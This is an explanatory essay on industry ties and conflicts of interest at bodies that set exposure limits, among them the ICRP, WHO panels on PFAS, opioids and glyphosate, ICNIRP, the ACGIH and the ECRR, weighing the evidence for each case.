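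The ICRP's constitution requires trustees to declare any interest in a transaction with the charity and to leave a discussion in which a personal interest could conflict with their duty to it. This covers a trustee whose firm wants to sell the ICRP a website, but it doesn't obviously cover one whose employer would have to pay to meet a lower dose limit, since that interest belongs to the employer. The ICRP relies instead on a code of ethics, which asks members to act independently and for the public benefit, and on the principle that they don't represent their employer or country.

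A stricter rule on conflicts of interest would be hard to write, because almost everyone who understands radiation protection works for an organisation that uses or regulates radiation. Excluding every member whose employer had a stake would leave almost no one to take part. Publishing each member's interests would be more practical, but the ICRP's constitution doesn't require it.

### The Japanese power companies

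The best-documented case of industry money reaching ICRP members comes from Japan. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese parliament set up an independent commission of inquiry with the power to demand records from government and companies. One sentence in its 2012 report, which ran to some 600 pages, disclosed that the power companies had for years paid for Japanese scientists to attend ICRP meetings abroad. Hisako Sakiyama, a doctor on the commission, pointed out the sentence to a reporter, and the Associated Press' *AP Exclusive* (2012) made the payments widely known that December.

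Sakiyama explains in *What was clarified by The National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that the Federation of Electric Power Companies passed the money through a public-interest organisation called the Radiation Effects Association. Eight Japanese scientists were then ICRP members. Ohtsura Niwa, who held Japan's only seat on the Main Commission, confirmed to the Associated Press that the industry paid for flights and hotels, and for foreign members' visits to Japan. Niwa denied that this affected the science. Niwa explained that costs added up and that members flew economy except on the longest routes. Niwa had also spent personal money on ICRP projects and on decontamination in Fukushima. The federation declined to comment.

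The inquiry also obtained the federation's internal records, which are more damaging than the air fares. In one document the federation recorded that "all of the power companies' requests" about the ICRP's 2007 recommendations had been accepted. It planned to ensure that the next Basic Safety Standards were no stricter than necessary. It hoped for research showing that the risk from radiation doesn't build up over a lifetime, because regulators might then relax the dose limits. It also wanted studies that would prevent strict rules on diseases other than cancer. A former vice-president of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, wanted the industry to watch research trends so that "bad researchers" did not take over the field.

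Sakiyama concludes that the companies pressured ICRP members and got what they asked for. The records establish the pressure, but they are weaker evidence that it worked, because lobbyists have a strong incentive to exaggerate their success to the companies that pay them. The 2007 recommendations kept the existing dose limits and the linear no-threshold model, so any request for looser limits failed. If the companies asked the ICRP to leave the limits alone, they got what they wanted, but so did many others, including the professional societies that had opposed a radical overhaul. The quoted records don't list the requests, so the federation's boast can't be checked against each one.

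Some of the Japanese members held views that the ICRP did not adopt, which also counts against the idea that they steered it. Kazuo Sakai, who had worked from 1999 to 2006 at the institute funded by the power companies, called the linear model just a "tool" and doubted its scientific basis. Yoshiharu Yonekura, who headed Japan's National Institute of Radiological Sciences, told the Associated Press that low doses might even be good for people. Sakai also said he had made clear before joining the institute that nobody would improperly influence his science. Even if that is true, the institute could still have hired people whose views it already liked.

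The payments may have mattered more inside Japan. ICRP members sat on the panels that advised the prime minister's office and the education ministry after the accident. In December 2011 a government working group that included some of them judged that the risk at 20 mSv a year, the threshold for evacuation, was sufficiently low compared with other causes of cancer. A panel with the same scientific knowledge but no connection to the power companies might have been more reluctant to compare fallout, which the children of Fukushima had not chosen, with risks people choose, such as smoking. But the government had its own reasons to limit evacuation and compensation, and it might have chosen 20 mSv whoever sat on the panel.

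### Critics from inside and outside

Karl Morgan's criticism of the ICRP is awkward for it because he helped to build it. Morgan, an American physicist, ran radiation protection at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for nearly thirty years and chaired the ICRP committee that set limits for radioactive substances inside the body. In *Changes in International Radiation Protection Standards* (1994), he accused the ICRP of staying silent while the nuclear powers tested bombs in the atmosphere. He thought this was because most ICRP members in the early 1960s either worked for the weapons industry or got most of their research money from it.

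Morgan knew these people, so his description of where they worked deserves weight. His explanation of their silence is an inference, and his own career complicates it. Although he too was paid by a laboratory that the bomb programme had built, he became one of the field's most outspoken advocates of lower limits.

He complained more specifically that in the late 1970s the ICRP raised the permitted intake of a number of radioactive substances while evidence of harm from radiation was growing. These increases, at least, were in the direction that employers would have wanted. But the ICRP had also changed its method. It used to limit the dose to whichever organ was most affected, and it now added up the risk to all the organs, which raised some permitted intakes and lowered others. A committee with no ties to the industry could have made the same change for scientific reasons, so the increases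 don't show whether the ICRP wanted to please the industry.

Rosalie Bertell, an epidemiologist and Catholic nun who wrote *No Immediate Danger* (1985), attacked the way the ICRP recruits. She saw it as a closed club of physicists, radiologists and officials who used or promoted radiation, with hardly any room for public health specialists. An epidemiologist now chairs the committee on radiation effects and several others sit on it, so her complaint about missing disciplines is less valid than it was. Her complaint about the closed club remains more valid, at least for the Main Commission.

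In *Vested interests*, Fassert and Kasperski (2021) make a newer version of this argument about the whole field. They argue that the ICRP, the IAEA and UNSCEAR became a "monolithic bloc" after Chernobyl through alliances and co-options, and that scientists who disagreed were dismissed as activists. Their best example is from the late 1980s, when Soviet experts in Moscow wanted a lifetime limit of 350 mSv for people living on land contaminated by the accident. ICRP representatives supported them, including Pierre Pellerin, head of the French radiation protection service. Scientists in Belarus and Ukraine objected on scientific grounds and even more on ethical ones.

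Spread over seventy years, 350 mSv is 5 mSv a year, the public limit that the ICRP had abandoned in 1985. Its representatives' support for the figure is therefore surprising, although the ICRP does allow higher doses after an accident. The episode is good evidence that outside experts lent their standing to a government that badly needed it, but weaker evidence of a monopoly, because the local scientists largely won. In 1991 Ukraine and Belarus passed laws that started from 1 mSv a year.

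### The 1959 agreement between WHO and the IAEA

Many of the same critics blame an agreement that WHO and the IAEA signed in 1959. Each organisation must consult the other before starting a programme in which the other may have a substantial interest, "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The agreement also allows them to keep some information confidential. The IAEA's statute requires it to promote nuclear energy, and campaigners read the agreement as giving it a veto over WHO's work on radiation and health. They kept a vigil outside WHO's headquarters in Geneva every working day for ten years from April 2007.

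Their main evidence is a 1995 WHO conference on Chernobyl in Geneva, whose full proceedings never appeared. Hiroshi Nakajima, WHO's director-general at the time, later blamed this on WHO's legal ties to the IAEA. WHO replies that UN agencies routinely sign agreements with such clauses, and that this one expressly preserves its right to work on every aspect of international health.

WHO's reading of the text is more convincing, since a duty to consult is not a duty to obey. Its later publications also make a strict veto hard to believe. In 2013 it published its own assessment of Fukushima, which estimated higher lifetime risks of several cancers for infants in the worst-affected places, and Japanese officials complained that it had overstated the danger. A milder version of the charge is more plausible. WHO has had little money and few staff for radiation work, so it may well let a larger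 partner take the lead without anybody invoking a treaty.

The agreement doesn't mention the ICRP and gives the IAEA no control over its limits, but it matters because WHO would be the obvious organisation to check the ICRP's work from a public health standpoint. If WHO has neither the staff nor the will to do so, the ICRP loses one of the outside critics that improved it in the 1950s.

### Scarce experts and unpaid work

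Defenders have a good explanation for why the same organisations keep turning up, which is that few people have the necessary expertise. A committee on radiation doses needs people who can model how plutonium moves from the lungs to the bones, and nearly all of them learned to do it at a nuclear laboratory or a radiation agency. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave the ICRP with less expertise. But the scarcity of experts explains who the candidates are better than it explains who chooses among them. The member societies of IRPA, the international association of radiation protection specialists, have something like 18,000 members, and the ICRP has 81 elected seats. There must be several qualified people for many of those seats, and someone other than the Main Commission could make the choice.

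Defenders also point out that members work without pay. The constitution bars trustees from almost any payment by the ICRP beyond their expenses, so nobody joins for a salary, which guards against one kind of corruption. Instead, members' employers keep paying them while they do ICRP work. Employers also lend the ICRP some of its secretariat staff. Universities in poor countries can seldom afford this, which may be one reason why Africa has no seat.

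The ICRP also encourages elected members to have their employer or the meeting's host pay for their fares and hotels, and keeps a modest budget for those who can't arrange this. The Japanese arrangement was therefore an extreme case of the ICRP's normal practice of having others pay.

The ICRP could fairly cheaply ensure that no member needs a power company to pay for travel to its meetings. The Main Commission meets in person twice a year and each committee once, which makes 26 trips for the thirteen members of the Main Commission and 72 for the four committees of eighteen members each. If a trip costs C$4,000, all 98 cost C$392,000 a year, some of which the ICRP already pays. That total is almost a third of the ICRP's income, so it would need new money. But the sum is trivial for the governments that copy its limits into law, and they could share it.

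### Decisions that cost the industry money

The ICRP has made several decisions that hurt donors or employers, which it should rarely do if they controlled its limits. The best known is the 1990 cut in the workers' limit, made over French objections. It made two more while Japanese power companies were paying for travel.

In November 2009 the ICRP roughly doubled its estimate of the lung cancer risk from radon and halved the highest benchmark it recommended countries set for radon in homes. In April 2011 it cut the workers' limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20, because people were developing cataracts at lower doses than it had assumed. No government or company had been pressing for the lower eye limit, which meant that hospitals had to change how some doctors work beside X-ray machines and nuclear companies had to start measuring eye doses they had previously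 ignored.

These decisions make direct control very unlikely, but they don't rule out a subtler influence on which questions the ICRP takes up. The ICRP lowered the eye limit after researchers had counted cataracts, and it raised the radon risk estimate after they had counted cancers in miners and householders. Data can't correct the public limit of 1 mSv in the same way, because any harm at that dose is too small to measure, so that limit depends much more on what the thirteen members think tolerable. Even without being paid to, people who have spent their careers in hospitals, laboratories and agencies that use radiation may sincerely accept a risk that someone living near a nuclear plant would not.

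## Industry ties on WHO panels and whether such ties change results

WHO has stricter written rules on its experts' interests than the ICRP. Scientists who join a WHO guideline group must declare relevant interests before starting work and agree that WHO may publish them. WHO takes no company money for guidelines. The ICRP accepts company money and doesn't require its members to publish their interests. Yet since 2016 WHO has faced at least three public disputes about who wrote its advice and who was paying them, and its rules did not settle any of these disputes.

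### How WHO vets its experts

Staff in a WHO technical unit, such as the one that handles water, plan each guideline and look for people to write it. An internal review committee approves the plan at the start and the text at the end. Some units advertise for experts. In its *Call for Experts* (2025), WHO sought about 12 unpaid scientists to advise on industrial chemicals in food and water, kept the choice to its "sole discretion" and did not commit to giving rejected applicants reasons. WHO staff therefore control membership, whereas at the ICRP sitting members do. This makes WHO panels less likely to perpetuate themselves, but outsiders still can't see whom WHO turned away.

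Each candidate fills in a declaration form. The guidelines that WHO adopted in 2014, and that its staff manual still applied in 2026, cover interests from the previous four years, including consulting fees, research grants, shares and patents, as well as the interests of a spouse, child or employer. Staff describe fees or shares worth more than 5,000 dollars from one company as "significant". A scientist who helps to lead an organisation with a fixed public position on the subject may also have to declare that, since they would probably defend the position.

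The official responsible for the meeting reviews the forms first. If anyone on a guideline group declares a possible conflict, the WHO manual requires the unit to consult the organisation's compliance office. The expert may then take part with a public disclosure, or be excluded from some or all of the work. Staff are supposed to ask whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might think the result tainted. But the unit does most of the judging, and it has a reason to be lenient when it needs an expert who is hard to replace.

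Before a group first meets, WHO publishes the candidates' names and short biographies and gives the public at least two weeks to report interests that the candidates left out, although senior officials can waive this step. The finished guideline includes a summary of declared interests, but the declaration forms stay confidential. Company employees may supply essential information for a guideline but cannot attend the meeting where the group decides on its recommendations.

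WHO's conflict-of-interest rules leave much to discretion. The chair must have no real or perceived conflict, but WHO only aims for a majority of the other members to have none. A grant that ended five years ago doesn't count. *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined the guidelines that the review committee had approved since 2007 and concluded that WHO could still improve how it reports interests.

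### A water guideline with no named authors

PFAS are a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in firefighting foam, waterproof fabrics and food packaging. PFOS and PFOA are by far the most studied. WHO began work on drinking-water values for these two in 2017. On 29 September 2022 it released a draft proposing 0.1 micrograms per litre for each and 0.5 micrograms per litre for all measurable PFAS together.

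WHO usually derives such a value from an estimate of how much of a chemical a person can safely take in over a lifetime. This time its experts did not attempt that and instead based the values on what water treatment could achieve. The reason given in the draft, as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, was that uncertainty about which health effect mattered most was "too significant".

On 10 November, 116 scientists asked WHO to revise the draft thoroughly or withdraw it. In Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists Letter* (2022), they accused the drafters of playing down evidence on cancer, liver damage, cholesterol and the immune system. For example, the drafters had called the link with raised levels of a liver enzyme "small", although scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tied such levels to more disease and death. The scientists also thought the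 values too lax even as a target for treatment plants, which can routinely reduce both chemicals to undetectable levels. They asked WHO to name everyone who had written or reviewed the draft and to list their affiliations and interests.

The signatories did not accuse any particular author of working for industry, and could hardly have done so because they did not have the authors' names. WHO replied that it would list the contributors in the final document, according to The New Lede's *Scientists speak out against WHO draft guidelines for PFAS in drinking water*. It published a list in January 2023, after the public comment period had closed, and critics could not tell whether the list was complete. The signatories had given their own affiliations, which included several environmental groups.

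WHO's proposed values looked weak beside the newest American and Danish ones (Southerland and Birnbaum, 2023, *What Limits Will the World Health Organization Recommend for PFOA and PFOS*). The table below adds two limits that were already in force and uses nanograms per litre, so WHO's 0.1 micrograms per litre appears as 100.

| Authority | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2018 | 200 | PFOA alone |
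| WHO draft, 2022 | 100 | PFOA alone |
| European Union, 2020 | 100 | Twenty PFAS together |
| Canada, 2023 proposal | 30 | All measured PFAS together |
| US EPA, 2023 proposal | 4 | PFOA alone |
| Denmark | 2 | Four PFAS together |
| US EPA interim advisory, 2022 | 0.004 | PFOA alone |

The highest official value for PFOA alone is 50,000 times the lowest. Given that range, a lax draft can be explained without assuming that its author was corrupt. The EPA didn't rely on health alone either. Its health goal for both PFOA and PFOS was zero, but it proposed a limit of 4 nanograms per litre because that was about the least that laboratories could measure reliably. The scientists had a stronger complaint about the way WHO mixed judgements about health with judgements about practicality. If its experts thought a lower value would cost poor countries too much, they could have published an estimate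 of the harm and then said how much of it they were accepting to keep costs down.

WHO has since started again. *PFOS and PFOA in Drinking-water* (WHO, 2025) reports that WHO received 25 sets of comments and that a broader review now supersedes the old one. *WHO Initiatives to Evaluate PFAS (Phase 1)* (Bhat, 2025) describes how staff and advisers combined nearly a hundred existing databases and selected 18 PFAS and six kinds of health effect for closer study. The European Commission's environment department paid part of the cost, which the rules allow because they bar only commercial funding.

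WHO originally planned to include PFOS and PFOA in an update due by early 2023, according to Environmental Protection Network's *WHO Guidelines for Drinking-Water Quality* (2022). WHO's *Request for data on PFAS* (2026) now gives 2027 as the date for its values, ten years after it began work on them. Until then, WHO advises governments to keep concentrations as low as reasonably practical, which is little help to a water company choosing a filter. Bhat also notes that the final values "will consider pragmatic aspects", so cost and feasibility will be debated again, this time with named experts involved.

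### Two withdrawn guidelines on opioids

On 22 May 2019, two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused WHO of letting Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shape its advice on pain. They announced their findings in *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence* (2019), from Clark's office. They said Purdue had funded organisations, people and research behind two WHO documents, one from 2011 on national drug policy and one from 2012 on children with persisting pain. Their most concrete evidence was a similarity in wording. According to NBC News' *U.N. agency is accused of helping Purdue Pharma spread opioid epidemic* (2019), they accused WHO of repeating Purdue's claim that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent.

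WHO withdrew both documents within a month, but its explanation changed. In its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), dated 14 June, WHO cited "an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts of interest that certain experts had declared, and added that some of the advice was out of date. In a statement of 20 June, later reproduced in its journal in *Retraction of WHO guidance on opioid use* (2020), WHO gave new scientific evidence as the reason and said that withdrawal would "also address any issues" of conflict of interest. WHO did not say in either statement whether the ties had affected the advice.

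The first version is awkward because, if the experts had declared their interests, WHO knew about them, accepted them and published the guidelines anyway. Those guidelines predate the 2014 rules, but the episode shows that declaring interests does little to protect a panel once somebody powerful objects.

Purdue and the palliative care groups named in the report denied the allegations. One of those groups, the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, called the central claim false in its *Message from the Chair and Executive Director* (2019). In its *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2024), the World Medical Association complains that WHO acted without consulting doctors and left many of them without guidance in countries that have no law of their own on the subject. This is a serious loss because poor countries already receive few opioids.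 A commission convened by *The Lancet* estimated in 2017 that low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of the roughly 300 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids distributed each year.

The critics had a valid scientific objection, whether or not industry money influenced the advice. Pain News Network's *WHO Guideline Only Recommends Opioids for Children Who Are Dying* quotes the withdrawn advice that there was "no need to fear accidental death or dependence", which is far too confident about any opioid. WHO's replacement guideline on children's chronic pain is much narrower.

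The replacement for the 2011 document came out in 2025. Julia Downing co-chaired the group behind it, according to IAHPC (2025). She heads the International Children's Palliative Care Network, one of the organisations accused in the 2019 report. WHO's rules require a chair to have no conflict of interest, even a perceived one, so its officials evidently gave the accusation little weight by then.

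### Glyphosate, hazard and risk

In March 2015 WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the joint WHO and FAO group on pesticide residues (JMPR) found it unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. Many newspapers reported this as WHO contradicting itself.

IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose and by some route. It puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco because the evidence that each causes cancer is about equally convincing, although smoking kills far more people. JMPR assesses the risk from food, meaning how likely harm is at the doses people actually eat.

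JMPR kept its acceptable daily intake of glyphosate at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. Codex allows up to 30 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of wheat, so that person would need to eat two kilograms of wheat at the Codex maximum every day to reach the acceptable daily intake. IARC's human evidence came largely from farmers and others who had worked with glyphosate, who can be exposed to much more of it than anyone is through food.

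So both findings could be right, but the two groups also disagreed about some of the same evidence. IARC judged the animal studies sufficient to show cancer and found strong evidence of damage to genes. JMPR found no such damage in mammals that swallowed glyphosate, and could rule out cancer in rats but not in mice at very high doses. The difference between hazard and risk can't explain that disagreement, and critics raised the panel's industry ties in response to it.

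JMPR's chair was Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London who also held a senior post at the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body that gets much of its money from food and chemical companies. Angelo Moretto, another leading member of the panel, sat on the board of an ILSI institute. Neslen (2016), in *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk*, reported that in 2012 the ILSI group took $500,000 from Monsanto, which made glyphosate, and $528,500 from CropLife International, a trade body representing Monsanto and its competitors. The German campaign group Testbiotech made the fullest case against the two men. After Boobis objected, Bauer-Panskus (2016) corrected one detail in *The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) and the review of glyphosate* to make clear that Boobis had attended a meeting of a tobacco company's group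 but was not a member.

Boobis said that his ILSI posts were unpaid. WHO's general position, in correspondence posted by the American environmental group NRDC, was that JMPR and IARC do complementary work under the same rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules don't cover this case well. A copy of the declaration form on a United Nations site treats a research institution with substantial industry funding as a commercial entity, but its question about employment is about paid work, so an unpaid chairman could answer no. But under WHO's 2014 guidelines, a chair should be free of any *perceived* conflict, and a seat on the board of an institute that took half a million dollars from the product's maker surely creates one.

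IARC's glyphosate panel also had an adviser with outside ties. Christopher Portier worked part-time for an American environmental group, and within days of the panel's announcement he signed up as a consultant to lawyers suing over glyphosate. The largest relevant study has since supported JMPR's position. This American study, published in 2017, followed about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides, most of whom had used glyphosate. It reported no overall link between glyphosate and cancer, including the type of lymphoma that had worried IARC.

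Neither body changed its conclusion, and JMPR's safe intake level stands. The chair's ties may have mattered less than the choice of studies. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared how IARC and the EPA had assessed whether glyphosate damages genes. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99% of which found no damage. IARC had relied mostly on published papers, 70% of which did find damage. JMPR also reads company studies. Even an expert with no industry ties would probably conclude that glyphosate does not damage genes if given only the company studies.

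### ICNIRP's circle of members

ICNIRP, a private commission that recommends limits on exposure to radio waves and similar fields, has at most fourteen members and elects them itself. WHO has long encouraged governments to adopt ICNIRP's limits. Michael Repacholi, the first head of WHO's project on electromagnetic fields, had been ICNIRP's first chair.

Critics mainly object that the same people keep checking their own work. In 2014 WHO released draft chapters of a review of radio waves and health. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist whose own research links mobile phones to brain tumours, pointed out in 2017 that four of the six scientists in the review's core group were members of ICNIRP and a fifth was a former member. In 2022 two Norwegian critics, Else Nordhagen and Einar Flydal, traced nearly all the literature cited in support of ICNIRP's 2020 guidelines to a network of co-authors.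 Most of the 17 researchers at its centre had links to ICNIRP or to an American engineering body that also sets limits. They also found that committees ICNIRP had presented as independent included its own authors. Two members of the European Parliament, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, said in 2020 that several ICNIRP members had received research money from telephone companies.

ICNIRP answers that it chooses members for their expertise, bars industry employees, takes no industry money and publishes each member's declaration of interests. It also put a draft of the 2020 guidelines out for public comment. These safeguards are better than the ICRP's, but they mainly address financial ties, while critics object mostly that members share the same views. If all of a commission's members think that heating is the only proven harm from radio waves, they can meet every financial requirement and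 still elect nobody who doubts that view.

The co-author network is harder to interpret than Nordhagen and Flydal suggest. People in a small field write papers together, and without the same count for another small field, we can't tell whether 17 is suspiciously low. The overlap with WHO is more troubling, because WHO was supposed to provide the second opinion. Under the 2014 rules, someone who helps to lead a body with a fixed position on radio waves might well have to declare that role before reviewing the subject for WHO. WHO has since applied its usual procedure to a new task group on radio waves, and the *Public Notice* invites comments on the candidates before they start.

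### What happens to studies and votes

None of these disputes shows what the same panel would have decided without its industry ties. Researchers have tried to find out whether such ties change results by comparing many studies or votes.

In 2007 Anke Huss and colleagues compared 59 laboratory experiments on the effects of mobile phone radiation by funding source. At least one statistically significant effect was reported in 4 of the 12 experiments funded only by industry and 9 of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The odds of reporting an effect were therefore about 0.11 times as high for the industry-funded experiments, and adjusting for study quality made little difference. Of the 14 experiments funded jointly by industry and public bodies, 10 found an effect, a share close to that for public or charitable funding. The numbers are small, and many of the effects were slight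 changes in brain waves that are not known to be harmful. But if funding does bias this literature, a panel that reviews it will be working from biased evidence.

Voting records give more direct evidence of whether ties affect panel decisions. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 members of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Because each committee votes on one drug at a time, she could compare members with and without ties who had seen the same evidence. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members without ties. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such tendency.

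If the pattern carries over to radiation, industry ties are a greater concern there than in medicine. Drug companies compete, so a scientist paid by several has no reason to favour one of them. Nuclear operators would all save money under a looser dose limit, and no rival industry profits from a stricter one.

A larger review, by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020), found a weaker effect. It pooled studies of whether conflicts of interest are associated with favourable recommendations for drugs and devices. Clinical guidelines with conflicts were about 26% more likely to be favourable, with a statistical uncertainty range from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. For advisory committee reports the figure was 20%, with a range from 1% less likely to 45% more likely. The overall result, also 26%, clearly differed from zero only when the team added opinion pieces and ordinary reviews.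 Companies may also seek out experts who already like their products, which could produce the same association without payments changing anyone's opinion.

### The workplace limits of the ACGIH

The closest parallel to a dose limit is the set of chemical limits that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has issued since the 1940s. Despite its name, the ACGIH is a private association, whose members mostly worked for government agencies and universities. A volunteer committee writes these "threshold limit values", the concentrations in workplace air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. In 1971 the US government made about 400 of them law, and many other countries copied the list.

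In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem examined the committee's published justifications and records to find out how it had arrived at these values. Unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 of the roughly 600 substances on the list, and for 15 of these they were the only evidence. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies but mostly failed to get them. They also found that since 1970 company employees had served as "consultants" to the committee, and that consultants from Dow and DuPont had taken the lead on chemicals their own employers made.

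Defenders of the ACGIH replied that consultants had no vote and that for many chemicals the manufacturer held the only data. Refusing to look at those data would have left workers with no limit for those chemicals. Both replies are fair, though the person who drafts a document usually has more influence over it than someone who only votes on it. Castleman and Ziem did not show that the 104 values were higher than those the committee had set without company help.

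Two years later, in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport tested the limits themselves. They looked up the human studies cited in the committee's 1976 justifications and found 158 cases where they could pair a measured exposure with the share of people who became ill. If the limits protected nearly everyone, studies of exposures at or below them should have found almost no illness. Only 11 found none, and in 8 everyone exposed had suffered some effect. The 1986 edition yielded 72 usable cases at or below the limits, with much the same result.

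Across all the chemicals, the limits bore little relation to how many people fell ill, but they matched the exposures in the cited workplaces surprisingly well. Roach and Rappaport inferred that the committee had largely set limits at levels industry was already achieving.

There is an innocent explanation for that match. Chemicals differ enormously in how poisonous they are, and employers take more care with the worst ones. Suppose that both the limit L and the typical exposure X fall as a chemical's toxicity T rises:

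log L = a − log T + error, and log X = b − log T + error

If the two errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between log L and log X is

r = variance of log T / (variance of log T + variance of the error)

Suppose toxicity typically varies by a factor of ten between chemicals and each error by a factor of three. Then r is about 0.8, even if the committee has never considered what a factory can achieve. A strong correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the committee set its limits to suit industry. The illness at or below the limits is harder to dismiss. Some of it was mild irritation, and researchers tend to study workplaces where people have complained, but Roach and Rappaport also found that the original investigators had often drawn less reassuring conclusions from their work than the committee did.

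Even if both papers are right, together they don't show that industry ties changed the limits. Castleman and Ziem documented ties but didn't measure their effect on the limits. Roach and Rappaport measured a leaning towards what was achievable. A committee of government hygienists with no ties might have the same leaning, because they would want limits that factories would obey.

The ACGIH's later revisions suggest that scrutiny, at least, can change limits. Rappaport (1993) examined 27 substances whose limits the ACGIH was revising in 1991 and 1992. The ACGIH's typical cut was by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between 1946 and 1988, and by a factor of 7.5 from 1989 to 1991. New toxicological findings are unlikely to explain such a change in three years, so the criticism probably contributed. The larger cuts seemed to apply only to carcinogens, and 27 substances already up for revision are not a representative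 sample of the list. By the 2000s, industry groups were suing the ACGIH over limits they considered too strict.

A better test would compare how bodies with different industry ties judged the same chemicals. Linda Schenk and colleagues (2008) compiled the limits that 18 organisations had set for 1,341 substances, but only 25 had a limit from all 18. Even with more overlap, the test would be difficult because many of these organisations borrow from one another and from the ACGIH.

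Nobody could repeat Roach and Rappaport's test on the ICRP. It has changed its main limits too few times for a correlation, and it openly asks operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so a link between its advice and what industry can manage would not be surprising. The route of influence that Castleman and Ziem uncovered also hardly exists at the ICRP, because no company owns the data on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American and Japanese governments pay for that research, and scientists worldwide have reanalysed it.

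WHO's panels on chemicals are much more exposed to industry influence. JMPR depends on manufacturers' own tests, and in its 2026 request for data on PFAS, WHO said it was particularly interested in unpublished health studies. It promised to protect confidential ones and publish only summaries or key studies. The companies that made these chemicals may well hold results that nobody else has, so WHO is right to ask for them. But a reader who wants to know the basis for the 2027 values could request a study and not receive it, as happened to Castleman and Ziem in the 1980s.

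## Rival committees and the test of their claims

The European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR) has argued since its first report in 2003 that the ICRP underestimates radiation risk by a factor of hundreds. Other scientists think the ICRP overestimates it, and that small doses do little or no harm. Both groups predict how many people should fall ill, so researchers can test their claims, which they cannot do with complaints about mandates.

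### A committee that began with the Greens

In 1997 the Green Group in the European Parliament held a conference in Brussels on the new Euratom directive, which set dose limits but also allowed companies to recycle slightly radioactive waste into consumer goods. The Greens had tried to amend the directive with little success, because the Parliament could only give an opinion. The conference therefore resolved to set up its own scientific committee, which ECRR (2010) calls "a spontaneous creation of Civil Society". The committee was to assume nothing from earlier science and to stay independent of the ICRP, UNSCEAR and national agencies.

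The European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR) gained some political backing from a European Parliament workshop in February 1998. Rosalie Bertell, a longtime critic of how the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recruits its members, argued there that the commission favoured the nuclear industry. According to the ECRR, the ICRP's scientific secretary, Jack Valentin, replied that anyone who found its advice questionable was free to consult somebody else. Several members of the Parliament responded by supporting the drafting of the ECRR's 2003 report, along with two charitable trusts.

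The ECRR has no formal link to the European Union, though its name suggests an official body. In 2003 a British minister, Hazel Blears, told the House of Commons that it was not an advisory committee to the European Commission or Parliament. Its first chair was Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist whose own work had met years of disbelief. Its scientific secretary, Christopher Busby, edited the 2003 and 2010 reports, and Green Audit, the small environmental research group he worked with, published them.

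### Averages and hot particles

The ECRR's best argument concerns how the ICRP averages dose, usually by dividing the absorbed energy by the mass of a whole organ or tissue. This makes sense for gamma rays from outside the body, which pass through the whole organ. But an alpha particle from a speck of plutonium in the lung travels only a few hundredths of a millimetre. A few cells next to the speck receive a great deal of energy and the rest receive none, yet the average over the lung looks tiny. Chemistry may matter too, because a radioactive atom that attaches to DNA will do its damage where it is most harmful.

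The ICRP has accepted part of this. *ECRR2003報告における新しい低線量被曝評価の考え方* (Yamauchi [山内], 2004), a set of slides for a Kyoto University seminar, quotes the ICRP's 1990 recommendations as saying that averaging is unrealistic for certain low-energy electrons from atoms bound to DNA. The ICRP disagreed about particles, arguing in 1977 that an uneven dose probably causes fewer cancers than an even one because the cells closest to a particle die and so cannot become tumours.

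The ECRR's remedy is to keep the ICRP's calculation and multiply the result:

ECRR dose = ICRP dose × W<sub>J</sub> × W<sub>K</sub>

W<sub>J</sub> allows for the physical pattern of the exposure and W<sub>K</sub> for the chemistry of the element. For strontium-90, a product of bomb tests and reactors that behaves like calcium in the body, W<sub>J</sub> is 30 and W<sub>K</sub> is 10, so the dose rises 300-fold. The 2010 report gives these values for W<sub>J</sub>:

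| Exposure | W<sub>J</sub> |
|---|---|
| Ordinary radiation from outside the body | 1 |
| Two external doses within 24 hours | 10 to 50 |
| Natural potassium-40 inside the body | 1 |
| Atoms that decay twice in succession inside the body | 20 to 50 |
| Insoluble particles inside the body | 20 to 1,000 |
| Uranium and other heavy elements inside the body | 2 to 2,000 |

These ranges are very wide. Plutonium also has a W<sub>K</sub> of 10 to 50, so an insoluble particle of it could in principle carry a combined factor anywhere from 200 to 50,000. (The report does settle on single values when it lists doses for particular substances.)

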